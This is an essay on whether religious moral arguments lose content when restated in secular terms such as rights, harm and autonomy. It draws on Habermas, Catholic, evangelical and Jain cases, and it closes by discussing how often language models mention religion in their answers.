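Habermas's best-known example of a successful translation begins with the verse in Genesis in which God creates human beings in his own image. Gleason's *From Jürgen Habermas to George Lindbeck* quotes Habermas's remark that the idea of equal human dignity, which deserves unconditional respect, "salvages the substance" of the biblical phrase. On Gleason's reading, Habermas thinks the verse expresses a moral intuition that other words can also name, and that nonbelievers already have this intuition, although they may have half forgotten it. Habermas said that anyone listening to Martin Luther King, secular or not, will understand what he means.

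*Faith and knowledge* (Habermas, 2001), a speech given shortly after the attacks of 11 September, drew a different conclusion from the same verse. In his reading, human beings resemble God in being free, but they are also his creatures, and no human being is another's creator. Someone who chooses another person's genes to suit their own preferences therefore takes God's place, though they are only that person's equal. Habermas argued that people can follow this reasoning without believing in God. He also suggested that Christians who claim basic rights for embryos outside the womb are trying, "perhaps prematurely", to translate the image of God into constitutional language.

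These two secular arguments from one verse raise different questions. A reader told that the image of God means equal dignity will ask who has that dignity, and whether an embryo does. A reader told that it means no human being may design another will ask who is choosing the genes, and whether the future child could agree. This second reader could object to the choice even if she thought embryos had no rights. A theologian might accept both arguments, and a patient writer could explain both, but the phrase "human dignity" alone would leave one of them out.

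Habermas thought some translations had fallen short. "When sin turned into guilt, something was lost," he said. The German text in *2001 Friedenspreis Reden* (Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels, 2001) adds that an offence against God's commandments had become a violation of human laws. He connected the loss with forgiveness, because people who want forgiveness also wish they could undo the suffering they caused, and no compensation can do that, least of all for the dead. He said the lost hope of resurrection leaves a noticeable emptiness.

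Suppose a Christian has wronged a friend who has since died. She can still ask whether God forgives her, whether she has truly repented and whether God will make things right for her friend. If she instead thinks of guilt only as breaking a human rule, she can ask whether she has compensated the friend's family. She may also feel that something remains unsettled but have no question that expresses it.

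In the German text, Habermas also found Kant's attempt to turn the biblical idea of radical evil into philosophy less convincing, and said we still have no adequate concept for the difference between the morally wrong and the profoundly evil. Gleason notes that Kant published the attempt in 1793 and suggests that we may have waited long enough for a translation if nobody has done better since.

A defender of Habermas can answer that secular language changes too. In an acceptance speech transcribed on a blog, Habermas (2016) argued that the long debate about faith and knowledge turned biblical images into metaphysical concepts and changed philosophy. Secular writers may therefore later gain concepts they lack now. This is little help to someone who needs an explanation today, because a writer must either use vocabulary that readers already understand or teach them more.

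### Who does the translating

Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American Protestant philosopher, objected that requirements like Rawls's are unfair to believers. He wrote that many religious people believe they ought to base their decisions about justice on their religion, and "do not view it as an option". Their faith concerns the whole of their lives, including politics. If the state guarantees them freedom of religion, it cannot also expect them to set their religion aside whenever they argue about a law.

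Habermas found this compelling, so he relaxed the rule for ordinary citizens. Wolterstorff would also let legislators rely on religious reasons, but Habermas thought a religious majority could then use the government to impose its will. He acknowledged the objection that believers still have to adapt to the priority of secular reasons, an effort secular citizens are spared. Part of his answer was that secular citizens must share the work of translation and stay open to the possibility that a religious argument contains some truth.

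A believer who asks a chatbot to translate her religious reasons into secular terms is spared almost all the burden of doing it herself, but she may also lose her part in the work. In the conversations Habermas had in mind, a believer could hear her neighbour's version and say, "No, that isn't what I meant." A believer who asks a chatbot because she doesn't yet understand her church's teaching doesn't know enough to correct its version.

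The sociologist Craig Calhoun doubted whether "translation" was the right word for restating religious arguments in secular terms. In *Translation and transformation*, published on The Immanent Frame, he argued that an argument's meaning can depend on the experiences and practices of the people who use it. An unbeliever might learn something from a secular version of one of Aquinas's proofs of God. But Aquinas was trying to turn a faith he already had into knowledge, and an argument designed to convince unbelievers would not do the same thing.

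Calhoun also thought that people who come to understand each other across a deep difference often change in the process. Some old disputes between Protestants and Catholics faded without being settled because they no longer seemed important to either side. This happened, for example, when committed Christians became more concerned with answering people who had no religion.

Habermas can reply that he, too, described a learning process on both sides. Calhoun acknowledged this but thought Habermas still imagined people who reach new understandings without themselves changing. A better reply may be that change is not necessarily loss. Two churches that stop quarrelling over a minor point of doctrine may have been right to stop, but they reached that position through a long history of dealing with each other. When a believer reads a chatbot's explanation, only her religious outlook is at stake,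 and she may not know that it is changing.

### Words that depend on a way of life

The Protestant theologian George Lindbeck gave a more general reason to expect loss. He compared a religion to a language and a culture, which people must learn before they can have certain experiences or make certain claims. As Gleason explains, Lindbeck would say that a Protestant learns what "sin" means together with grace, judgment, confession, the fall and the crucifixion, rather than first having an intuition and then looking for a word to express it. A translator who only replaces the word with a secular equivalent leaves behind the beliefs and practices from which the intuition came.

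Gleason replies that secular people may have kept more of this background than Lindbeck allows. Christians and secular philosophers share many words, including "responsibility", "autonomy" and "emancipation", partly because philosophy took ideas from Christianity and early Christian theology took ideas from the Greeks. He proposes that people compare what follows from the words they share instead of looking for exact equivalents. For example, a Christian and an atheist who agree that justice requires them to open a soup kitchen can open it together.

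This works well for the soup kitchen, but it is a riskier way to check an explanation, because people who agree about one case may disagree about the next. For example, an opponent of IVF who cares only about embryos and one who accepts the whole Catholic argument will both object to a clinic that discards embryos. If the clinic stops discarding them, only the second will still object.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre recalled that Captain Cook's sailors asked some Polynesians why men and women could not eat together. They heard that it was *taboo*, but could learn little about what the word meant. Some forty years later, King Kamehameha II abolished Hawaii's taboos with surprisingly little resistance. MacIntyre inferred that the rules had once belonged to a set of beliefs that made sense of them, and that without those beliefs they looked like arbitrary prohibitions.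 A sympathetic writer who meets a religious rule whose original beliefs have been forgotten may be tempted to supply a new reason, such as hygiene or safety, so that the people who follow it don't seem foolish.

In a well-known objection to calling beliefs untranslatable, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that if we can describe in our own language how someone else's concepts differ from ours, the difference is not as deep as we claimed. MacIntyre answered in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that a person can understand another tradition's language without being able to translate it. She can learn it as a child would, and only then can she tell what her first language cannot express. If he is right, an outsider can still learn to understand an untranslatable argument, provided she doesn't insist on hearing it in her own terms.

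Some single words raise the same problem. A *thick concept* describes and evaluates at once, as "cruel" and "brave" do, and religious moral teaching contains many of them. "Chastity" can't be neutrally restated as "not having sex", because the Catholic Church teaches that married people should be chaste too, and sex between spouses is not in itself a failure of chastity. "Not having sex outside marriage" is closer, but the Church holds that spouses can also offend against chastity, for instance by using contraception. Philosophers who follow John McDowell think any purely descriptive substitute for a thick concept will eventually give the wrong answer, because one has to understand why the people who use the concept care in order to know which new cases belong under it.

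Other philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, thought that a thick concept's description could be separated from the attitude it expresses. Even Bernard Williams, who gave thick concepts their name, allowed that a sympathetic outsider, such as an anthropologist, can learn to use one correctly without sharing the values behind it. An atheist could therefore explain chastity accurately, but she would have to say what Catholics believe marriage is for, which would take her beyond the vocabulary of rights, harms, autonomy and welfare.

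### The commitments of secular language

So far, this section has treated secular language as a plain background that religious language might or might not fit. Calhoun elsewhere criticises political theorists for treating secularism as the mere absence of religion when it is "a particular way of looking at the world". The anthropologist Talal Asad had already argued this in *Formations of the Secular* (2003), which examined how secular people came to think as they do about pain, agency and the body. In a 1986 essay, he had also argued that languages are unequal in power and that translation between them is more likely to change the weaker one.

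Saba Mahmood, an anthropologist who studied with Muslim women in Cairo, made a similar argument about the Danish newspaper cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. In a 2009 article, she observed that much of the public debate was about whether Muslims could impose a religious ban on others, or whether the cartoons were racist. Some devout Muslims described a different injury. They tried to live as Muhammad had lived, down to how he ate and spoke, and the cartoons felt like an attack on their relationship with him. Mahmood warned that Muslims who took their complaint to European courts as hate speech would have to describe it in terms that misrepresented it.

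The political theorist Andrew March replied that knowing how much an insult hurts does not settle what others owe the person insulted. His reply does not dispute Mahmood's description, but it limits what one can conclude from it. Asad's argument is also limited, because every vocabulary has commitments, including a theologian's. That secular language has them doesn't show that it distorts a particular argument. To show that it does, one must identify the premise lost in translation.

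The American legal scholar Robert Cover argued in the 1980s that liberal law is built on rights, while the basic word of Jewish law is *mitzvah*, a commandment or obligation. Liberal writers explain rights with the story of free individuals who agree to form a society, and Jews explain obligation with the story of Sinai, where God gave the law to a whole people. A Jewish girl who comes of age becomes *bat mitzvah*, someone bound by the commandments, whereas liberal law imagines coming of age as becoming free of parental authority.

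Restating a religious argument in secular terms can change what people argue about. Suppose a woman wants to lead her congregation in prayer. In the language of rights, the natural question is whether she has the same right to do so as a man. But according to the Mishnah, the early collection of rabbinic law, a person who is not under an obligation cannot fulfil it for others. A traditional jurist will therefore ask whether women have the same obligation to pray as men. In the 1980s, Joel Roth, a rabbi in the Conservative movement, argued that women could voluntarily take on the full obligation and so lead prayer. An equal-rights campaigner would welcome his conclusion, but might never have thought of asking for more duties.

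Rosensweig and Mermelstein, in *Rights and Duties in Jewish Law*, object that the contrast has led people to think Jewish law contains no rights at all. They rely partly on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that rights and duties are two sides of one relation. If an employer has a duty to pay a worker before sunset, the worker has a right to the money. They also argue that certain commandments are best understood as protecting individuals' rights, and that a law people must obey because it comes from God can contain more than obligations.

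Hohfeld's analysis works well for wages but less well for the Sabbath, because a Jew does not obviously owe any neighbour the duty not to light a fire. One could say God holds the corresponding right, but that would no longer be secular vocabulary. Mayse and Bamberger, in *Revisiting a Jurisprudence of Obligation*, return to Cover without giving up rights or romanticising Jewish law. An essay from the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs also finds both rights and obligations in the traditional Jewish view, and derives them from people's obligation to God under their covenants with him. On that account, it is correct to say that Judaism protects workers' rights, but this leaves out where the rights come from, which matters if a worker and an employer want to know whether they may agree to ignore them.

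### Reasons from inside the tradition

All of the major traditions discussed so far have members who give general reasons for their rules, though objections like these can obscure that. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave the best-known Catholic account of *natural law*, the morality that reason can reach without revelation. His *Summa theologiae* includes an argument against sex between unmarried people that a modern social worker could follow. He argued that children need a father as well as a mother to bring them up, and that sex outside marriage puts any resulting child at a disadvantage.

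Restating the Catholic rule in terms of harm therefore has a precedent in Aquinas. He also considered the case of a man who provides for the child, and answered that the law judges acts by what generally happens, not by what may happen in a particular case. A chatbot could repeat his argument about harm but leave out this principle. The reader would then treat her own careful arrangements as an exception, although Aquinas had explained why he would not allow one.

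Moses Maimonides made a similar argument a century earlier. He considered the forbidden foods unwholesome, and argued in his *Guide of the Perplexed* that the commandments as a whole aim at the welfare of the body and the soul. He criticised people who thought a law more divine if it had no purpose. But he also wrote that the law is concerned with the majority of cases and does not take account of the rare person whom a rule does not benefit. He thought it foolish to look for a reason behind every detail, such as why a particular sacrifice requires a lamb and not a ram. Accepting his explanation would therefore not permit a Jew to eat pork, even if laboratory tests showed it was safe.

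Other rabbis worried about giving reasons at all. The Talmud records a saying that God did not reveal the reasons for most commandments because he had revealed two of them, and Solomon, the greatest man in the world, stumbled over them. One was the reason Deuteronomy gives for forbidding a king to take many wives, "that his heart turn not away". The rabbis said Solomon decided that he could take many wives without this happening. According to the Bible, he took seven hundred, and they did turn his heart away.

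The reason for the rule Solomon broke came from scripture itself. He mistakenly treated a rule against taking many wives as a rule against letting his heart be led astray, and then relied on his own judgment of whether it would be. Secular restatements may invite the same mistake more often, because they regularly explain rules by the harm the rules prevent.

Muslim jurists have a developed theory of the law's purposes, the *maqāṣid*. Al-Ghazālī, who died in 1111, held that God's law protects five things: religion, life, the mind, lineage and property. The last four are easy to explain to anyone. A jurist can say that Islam forbids wine to protect the mind, and someone who knows nothing of the Qur'an will see the point. But al-Ghazālī insisted that by "benefit" he meant whatever preserves the purposes of the law, not simply what people find useful, and the first purpose on his list is religion.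 Jurists also forbid wine in amounts too small to intoxicate.

Some modern Muslim reformers give the purposes a larger role and use them to argue for new rulings. Their critics reply that a jurist who reasons this way can replace the texts with his own idea of what is good for people. Both sides can recognise this as a disagreement within Islam. As in the dispute over interest, a restatement in terms of welfare would describe the reformers' reasoning better than their critics'.

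Restating a religious argument can also be justified even if its defenders dislike the result, because plain words can expose a weak step. The Talmud says that a woman may in principle be among those who read from the Torah in the synagogue, but that she should not, because of "the honour of the congregation". On one common interpretation, this weighty-sounding phrase means that a woman's reading would embarrass the men, since people might think none of them could read. When the reason is put this way, a Jew can ask whether anyone in her own synagogue would be embarrassed.

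Orthodox Jews have argued about whether women may read from the Torah in synagogue. In 2001 Mendel Shapiro, an Orthodox rabbi and lawyer, maintained that a congregation could waive its own honour and let women read, though opponents dispute whether it can waive this kind of honour. Daniel Sperber, another Orthodox rabbi, appealed to a rabbinic principle of human dignity. Both men gave women who already wanted to read an argument that other Orthodox Jews might have to answer. Objecting to all restatement would protect weak arguments as well as strong ones, and would leave a tradition's vocabulary under the control of the people who already control it.

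### Always, sometimes, and when it matters

The most sweeping claim in this debate is that translation always loses content. If any lost association counts, this is true but unimportant, because a children's catechism also loses content and nobody thinks it changes the faith. Lindbeck meant something stronger when he wrote that the Bible, as mainstream Christians read it, claims to provide a framework "outside of which nothing can be equally well understood". This seems hard to test, because only someone who accepted the framework could judge it, and an unbeliever could always say that the framework distorted that person's judgment.

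Critics who say that translation loses something can also describe what was lost. Habermas explained in a few sentences what disappeared when sin became guilt, and he could do so because he was free to mention God, forgiveness and resurrection. Ordinary English is much larger than secular ethical vocabulary, and a writer can use all of it to describe a belief she does not hold. This weakens the case that outsiders cannot explain religious arguments, but it does not show that they can explain them using only the vocabulary of rights, harms, autonomy and welfare.

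A second, weaker claim is that translation *sometimes* loses content. One clear example establishes it, and there are several, including Habermas's own. When a dispute over women leading prayers is restated as a demand for equal rights, the listener doesn't learn that it depends on who is obliged to pray. Defenders of restatement can accept this claim, as Habermas did, and still look for better translations.

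For believers who use an explanation to decide what to do, a loss of content matters mainly if it changes their decision, and its size is a poor guide to whether it will. Replacing "the image of God" with "human dignity" drops the creator, a major theological omission, but a Christian wondering whether to help a beggar will probably reach the same answer with either phrase. Aquinas's remark about what generally happens is only one sentence long, but without it, an unmarried couple who have planned carefully for a child may conclude that his argument does not apply to them.

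Philosophers can show that a conclusion depends on a premise, but they cannot tell from the argument alone whether adherents depend on it too. A Catholic who avoids IVF because her bishop told her to may never have heard the premise about the sexual act, so losing it might not change what she does. It could change a great deal for her sister, who obeys only rules whose reasons she understands.

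## Communities that took up the language of rights and autonomy

Religious communities were restating their own arguments in the language of rights long before chatbots existed. Catholic bishops did it at a council, American evangelicals in politics, and Indian Jains in court. All three left records of what people argued about before and after the change, which philosophers cannot work out from the arguments alone.

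### Catholics and religious freedom

For about a century before the 1960s, the usual Catholic argument about religion and the state went roughly like this:

1. God has revealed one true religion, and societies as well as individuals owe it recognition.
2. Only what is true and good can have a right to exist in public, so error has no rights.
3. A Catholic state may therefore restrict the public worship and preaching of other religions.
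4. It may tolerate them if suppressing them would do more harm.

Franco's Spain largely worked this way. Protestants could worship in private, but a 1945 charter allowed only Catholic ceremonies in public. Catholics who disliked the arrangement could dispute the fourth step, for example by saying that repression invited reprisals against Catholics in Protestant countries, but they could not easily say that Spanish Protestants had a right to hold a procession.

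In the Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965), the world's Catholic bishops declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, by which they meant freedom from coercion. One of their main arguments starts from a religious duty:

1. Human beings have reason and free will, and therefore a duty to seek the truth, especially about God.
2. They can do this in a way that suits their nature only if nobody coerces them.
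3. So they have a right to freedom from coercion in religion, and this right rests on their nature and dignity rather than on their beliefs.
4. Governments may limit its exercise only to protect just public order.

On this account, rights belong to people and not to opinions, whether true or false. A Spanish Catholic could now ask whether a Protestant procession threatened public order, without first deciding whether tolerating it served the Church. In 1967 Spain passed a law that gave non-Catholic religions more freedom.

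The new argument raised new questions. The council counted protecting public morality as part of public order, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. It also warned that missionaries abuse their right if they use dishonourable persuasion, especially on poor or uneducated people. A priest who hands out food along with catechisms might have to consider whether he is doing this.

The bishops kept their religious premises. They appealed to the old teaching that faith must be free, and to Christ's refusal to impose the truth by force, while admitting that revelation does not state the right "in so many words". They also said that the declaration left "untouched" the traditional doctrine that societies have a moral duty toward the true religion. Someone who had heard only that the Catholic Church now defends religious freedom as a human right would hardly expect this second point. Catholics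 still have to work out what a society owes the true religion if it may not coerce anyone on its behalf.

Even the phrase "religious freedom" can mislead. The American bishops' (USCCB) introduction to *Dignitatis humanae* explains that religious freedom includes both "freedom from" and "freedom for", and that most people think of freedom as "freedom from".

### Why the bishops chose dignity over conscience

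The declaration owed much to John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit. In the 1950s his superiors had told him to stop publishing on church and state, but by 1964 he was one of the main drafters. In *The Declaration on Religious Freedom*, Murray recounts that the first two drafts based the right to religious freedom on the dictates of conscience. The bishops severely criticised this argument when they debated it in September 1964, and the third draft changed it. The final text bases the right on the dignity of the person.

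A right based on conscience doesn't protect the same people as one based on dignity, although both grounds sound modern and secular. If the right comes from obeying one's conscience, it is unclear why it should protect a man who joins a sect for money, or one who never thinks about religion. The final text says people keep the right even if they neglect their duty to seek the truth. Basing the right on conscience also suggests that a person may do something simply because he sincerely believes he should. In his notes to an English edition of the council's documents, Murray called this theory perilous.

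Murray also saw a gap in the argument from the duty to seek truth. An official could agree that a preacher must seek the truth, but reply that the preacher has plainly not found it and must not mislead others. Answering the official requires an argument about the limits of government, which Murray thought deserved more weight. The council did include a passage on these limits, which held that religious acts rise above earthly affairs, so a government that commands or forbids them exceeds its power.

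According to Wikipedia's article on *Dignitatis humanae*, the Second Vatican Council passed the declaration by 2,308 votes to 70. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who became the best-known traditionalist critic of the council, argued that it contradicted earlier authoritative teaching. His argument had strong support in an 1864 text by Pope Pius IX, which condemned the opinion that liberty of conscience and worship is every person's right.

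Defenders of the declaration usually answer that Pius IX was condemning a different liberty, one that treated religious truth as unimportant or had no proper limits. The council said it intended to "develop" the doctrine of recent popes. Murray, more candid than many defenders, thought the real obstacle for many opponents was the idea of development rather than religious freedom, and that theologians still had to explain how the Church had moved from its position in 1864 to its position in 1965. In 2005 Pope Benedict XVI described true reform as a mixture of continuity and discontinuity at different levels, which concedes part of Lefebvre's point.

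Some Catholics think the Second Vatican Council's declaration on religious freedom left older questions about religious coercion open, though most Catholics would probably be surprised that anyone still asks them. The British philosopher Thomas Pink argues that the declaration limits only what states may do on their own authority, not the Church's authority over people it has baptised. If he is right, a Catholic can accept the whole declaration and still ask whether the Church could authorise a state to enforce that authority.

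### Evangelicals and the right to life

Evangelical Protestants in the United States did not always agree that abortion was a grave wrong. In 1968 the biblical scholar Bruce Waltke argued that the law of Moses did not treat a fetus as a person, because Exodus does not prescribe death for someone who causes a miscarriage. He later changed his mind. In 1971 the Southern Baptist Convention, a large evangelical denomination, called for laws allowing abortion in cases such as rape, severe fetal deformity and likely damage to the mother's emotional health.

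The political scientist Andrew Lewis, in *The Rights Turn in Conservative Christian Politics*, argues that conservative Christians have since moved from protecting the community's morality to claiming liberties. Law & Liberty's *What the Abortion Debate Hath Wrought*, a review of his book, describes how opponents of abortion came to speak less about safeguarding sexual morality and more about a right to life. The National Right to Life Committee was a pioneer, connecting the rights of the unborn with the Declaration of Independence, the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

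These two arguments have different implications for abortion after rape. Someone who opposes abortion because it makes sexual misconduct easier has no obvious reason to object when the woman was raped. But if a fetus has a right to life, it is hard to see why that right should depend on how the fetus was conceived. People who speak of a right to life may still support an exception for rape, but they need a separate reason for it, such as the burden on the woman.

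Some believers adopted the new vocabulary and kept their religious grounds for it. An evangelical can say that an unborn child has a right to life because God made the child in his image. The Declaration of Independence also says that the Creator gave people their rights. A pastor may therefore see "right to life" as shorthand for what he already believed, while a secular ally in the same campaign accepts the phrase without the theology.

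Lewis argues more broadly that evangelicals learned to make rights arguments in the abortion debate and then used them in disputes over free speech and religious liberty. In Religion Dispatches' *How the Abortion Debate Turned the Christian Right On To Liberal Arguments*, he says that right-to-life language had won out among both activists and ordinary believers by the late 1980s and early 1990s.

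Free speech is the clearest example of what might have changed. Lewis (2016), in *Learning the Value of Rights*, notes that evangelical support for expanded speech rights would have been highly controversial only a generation earlier. An evangelical worried about pornography would ask whether a magazine corrupts the community, while one who wants to speak to women outside an abortion clinic asks whether the government may keep her away. Massachusetts had a law that kept people 35 feet from clinic entrances until the US Supreme Court struck it down in 2014. If an evangelical defends her speech outside a clinic by saying that officials should not decide what adults may hear, she has to explain why officials may make that decision for adults who buy the magazine.

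The book also covers capital punishment, church-state relations, healthcare and gay rights, according to a review in Public Discourse. Capital punishment shows that rights reasoning does not automatically extend from one issue to another. A right to life seems to raise the question of whether a murderer has one too, but many evangelicals reply that they meant the lives of the innocent, which brings back the old argument about what wrongdoers deserve.

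### Did abortion politics teach evangelicals to reason from rights?

Lewis compares what evangelical organisations argued with what evangelicals told pollsters. It would fit his account if the organisations took up the language of rights first and opinion followed. A reviewer for Reading Religion finds his rhetorical and statistical analysis convincing, and reports that he describes the shift as "episodic rather than linear".

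But conservative Christians were also losing cultural influence during these decades. As a group becomes a minority, it is less able to get the government to enforce its morals and has more use for protection from the government. Conservative Christians might therefore have turned to rights even if abortion had never become a political issue. Lewis himself told Religion News Service that they learned about minority politics as well as the language of rights from the fight over abortion, because opponents of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that legalised abortion nationally, found themselves outnumbered. It is hard to separate the effects of these two lessons by looking at trends over time.

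Evangelicals may also have been following their leaders. In the same interview, Lewis says that when ordinary supporters are unsure about a controversial issue, leaders tie it to abortion. A churchgoer might then support broader free speech because it helps the movement, without having thought much about rights. The reviewer for Public Discourse mentions a harsher explanation than Lewis's, common among secular liberals, that conservative evangelicals care only about their own freedom and power. A survey answer in favour of free speech could fit any of these explanations.

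It is also unclear how much evangelicals themselves changed the argument. The historian Daniel Williams has shown that Catholics were already opposing abortion in the name of human rights decades before *Roe*, so evangelicals who joined later may have adopted an existing argument. Lewis claims only that evangelicals converted to liberal language in "public life", and people who testify about constitutional rights may still study scripture elsewhere.

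### The Jain fast and the law of suicide

Jains in India had less choice about the vocabulary. *Sallekhana*, or *santhara*, is a vow to give up food, and eventually water, until death. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Santhara* mentions reports that about 200 Jains who are very old or fatally ill die this way each year. In 2006 a lawyer, Nikhil Soni, asked the Rajasthan High Court to treat the practice as suicide and have those who assist it prosecuted. Attempted suicide was then a crime in India.

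The Rajasthan High Court's *Nikhil Soni V/s Union of India* (2015) quotes at length the reply of a Jain association. Its religious argument is roughly this:

1. The soul is pure by nature, but karma, which Jains regard as a kind of matter, binds it to rebirth.
2. Violence means destroying life out of passion, according to the ancient teacher Umasvami. Suicide is violence of this kind against oneself.
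3. Someone facing an unavoidable calamity, severe drought, old age or an incurable disease may take a vow to fast, free of passion, so as to shed karma and take on no more.
4. So the fast is not suicide.

A Jain who accepts this will want to know whether the illness is incurable, whether the person has talked it over frankly with a religious teacher, and whether they have given up attachments and forgiven everyone. The person must not wish to live on, but must not seek a quick death either. The *Tattvartha Sutra*, which Jains attribute to Umasvami, lists the wish to die among the faults that spoil the vow.

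Two people might stop eating in exactly the same way, one to escape disgrace and the other in calm detachment. In the Jain sense, only the first has committed suicide. Soni's definition of suicide was intentionally killing oneself while knowing the likely result. Both people meet that definition, because the second also knows that he will die.

The Jain association had to persuade judges who applied the Constitution, so it did more than explain its own definition. It also argued that the fast might come under a right to die with dignity, which the Supreme Court had discussed in 1996 in connection with terminally ill patients. It cited British and American cases about respirators and feeding tubes, claimed a right of privacy, and said that a man has a "moral right to terminate his life", although elsewhere in the same reply it had insisted that the fast "is not giving up life".

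Lawyers often make several arguments when only one needs to succeed, so this does not show that the Jains were confused. But a right to die is most useful to someone who wants to die, and a Jain who takes the vow must overcome the wish to die. If Jains had won on this ground, the court would have protected the fast under a description that their teaching rejects.

### Whether an essential practice has to be compulsory

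Indian courts usually protect a religious practice under the Constitution only if it is *essential* to the religion. The Rajasthan High Court said the case depended on whether the fast met this test, and decided that it did not. The judges found no text that made the fast the only way to reach liberation from rebirth, and no evidence that most Jain ascetics had used it.

Jains had not claimed that everyone must take the vow to fast. They replied that few people can take it, because it requires an unshakeable conviction that the soul and the body are separate. Christians can likewise admire a monk's vows without thinking that every Christian must take them. Under the test, the fast's rarity counted against it, although Jains admired the fast partly because it was rare.

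The judges also held that no religious practice, "whether essential or non-essential", can include taking one's own life. So the Jains would have lost even if they had found a text that made the fast compulsory. The court distinguished the claim that the fast was not suicide from the claim that the Constitution protected it. It then ordered the state to treat the fast as suicide, though its findings did not discuss Umasvami's definition.

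Soni also alleged that families sometimes tied fasting people to a chair or bed and refused them food when they changed their minds. Jains replied that the slow process left time to reconsider. The judges made no finding on the allegation, but forcing someone to keep a vow is a problem for Jain ethics as well as for liberal ethics. The language of autonomy could help a Jain ask whether someone is still fasting voluntarily, a question that reverence for the fast might discourage.

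### The fast since 2015

The Supreme Court suspended the ruling on 31 August 2015, three weeks after the High Court gave it. According to The Hindu, Jain organisations had complained that the judges ignored the basic philosophy and tenets of their religion. In their petition, quoted by Rediff (2015), they called the fast a "vow taken to purify the soul". This description was closer to how Jains explain the practice to each other, although the petitioners still needed a court to fit the fast into a legal category.

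The suspension was still in force and the case still pending in June 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jain Monk Kshapakraj Munishri Shrutasagarji Maharaj Begins 'Yam Sallekhana'*. While the case was pending, the Supreme Court of India (2018) recognised a right to die with dignity for patients in a vegetative state or kept alive artificially. That right is wider than the one the Jain association could cite in its reply, but a conscious monk who gives up food is hardly such a patient.

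India also replaced its penal code in July 2024. The new code punishes attempted suicide only if the person means to compel or restrain a public servant. Helping someone to commit suicide is still a crime, so the families and teachers of people who fast have good reason to care whether the fast counts as suicide.

The essential-practice test may not last either. Nine Supreme Court judges have been considering the scope of religious freedom in a case that began with a Hindu temple's ban on women of menstruating age. One judge called the test "elitist in a way", and another said it can be used only as "an aid, not a test", according to Hindustan Times' *Nine-judge SC bench reserves verdict in Sabarimala reference*. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case* reported in November 2026 that a ruling was likely by 18 December. If the judges drop the test,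 lawyers for the Jains may no longer have to argue about whether the fast is compulsory.

It is harder to tell whether the court case has changed how Jains think. The Free Press Journal's report is about a monk who began the fast in June 2026 under a senior monk's guidance, while crowds came to seek his blessing. Manish Modi, a publisher in Mumbai, described the vow in purely religious terms. The filmmaker Shekhar Hattangadi, who spent five years researching the practice, said Jain philosophy regards it as both spiritual purification and an expression of "individual autonomy". That last phrase sounds legal, but the idea is not entirely foreign to Jains, since the Jain association, in its reply to Soni's petition, called man "the master of his own destiny".

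Another monk used the fast for an openly political purpose. IBC World News' *Jain seer's Sallekhana protest over board* reports that Gunadharanandi Maharaj announced a sallekhana to demand a state board for Jain welfare in Karnataka. In the same reply, the Jain association had told the court that its fast was quite unlike a hunger strike, because a hunger striker stops once he gets what he wants. Kar (2026) notes in *Hunger Strike* that the Madras High Court has held that a hunger strike was not attempted suicide under the old code. A fast to put pressure on officials might look more like the offence in the new code than the traditional vow does. India has a long history of political fasting, though, so the monk may not have got the idea from the litigation.

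### Separating the words from everything else

The Catholic case is the clearest example of a community choosing a new vocabulary, but the bishops' circumstances had changed too. Many lived in countries where Catholics were a minority, and others lived under communist governments that restricted the Church. Berkley Center's *Redemptor Hominis (Redeemer of Man) on Religious Freedom and Human Rights* shows that Pope John Paul II, who had been a bishop in communist Poland, appealed to the declaration in his first encyclical. Bishops who needed protection from their own governments had reason to stop asking when Catholic states may suppress error, whatever they thought about human dignity.

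To isolate the effect of the evangelicals' new vocabulary, a researcher would want to compare them with similar Christians who had lost just as much influence but stayed out of abortion politics. If those Christians took up free speech just as quickly, Lewis's explanation would look weaker. It is hard to think of such a group in the United States, where abortion has divided nearly every large church.

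The Jain evidence comes mostly from lawyers and journalists. Court papers show which arguments the lawyers thought might win, but contain little about what an elderly Jain discusses with her teacher before taking the vow. A historian would need sermons or records of such conversations from before and after 2006. Even then, a change in language might reflect fear of the police rather than a new understanding of the fast.

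Historians are more likely to write about a community whose arguments changed than about one that used the language of rights in court but kept preaching the same sermons. A collection of well-known cases may therefore make the change look more common than it is.

The drafts of the Catholic declaration come closest to a controlled comparison. The same bishops considered two grounds for the same right within about a year, in much the same political circumstances, and the two grounds led to different answers about people who ignore their consciences. But the bishops changed the first wording because they saw this difficulty in it, whereas a believer who reads a chatbot's restatement sees the new wording before considering any such difficulty.

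## Which moral vocabulary language models use by default

A believer who asks a chatbot a moral question gets an answer in the model's default vocabulary, unless she knows to ask for another. Researchers studying these defaults have measured three different things: whether a model mentions religion, which values it endorses, and what terms it uses to justify its answers.

Suppose the Catholic woman who wondered about sex before marriage asks a chatbot whether to sleep with her boyfriend. The chatbot might tell her to talk to her priest, and then reason entirely from consent and the risk of getting hurt. It might agree with her church that she should wait, but only because she could regret not waiting. Or it might tell her that sex promises a whole life to someone, and that she shouldn't make that promise with her body before she has made it in words. Only the third answer comes close to the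 church's reason, even though it contains no religious words.

### How often models mention religion

AllFaith, the benchmark in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, measures only whether models mention religion. Researchers at Brigham Young University, with colleagues at Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, wanted to detect *omissive bias*, a model's systematic failure to mention a relevant perspective. They asked each of 27 models the same 150 questions once, with no instructions about how to behave. The questions include "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?", "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" and "What happens after we die?"

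The researchers also used *LLM-as-judge*, a common method in which one language model scores the outputs of others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated each answer from 0 (no religion) to 4 (a mainly religious tone or a lot of religious material). The researchers counted every score above 0 as a mention. On average, the models mentioned religion in 8.4% of their answers. Grok 4.20 did so noticeably more often than the rest.

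The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper appeared in May 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since released newer models.

In one question, a user who regrets many mistakes from the past year asks what to do about them. GPT-5.4 advised her to sort them into those she could still fix, those that called for an apology and those she could not change, and to write a short rulebook for next year. The advice is sensible, but it does not mention confession, repentance or absolution, which many religious people would think of first. This omission resembles the loss that Habermas said occurred when sin turned into guilt, because the user learns how to make amends but not whether God forgives her.

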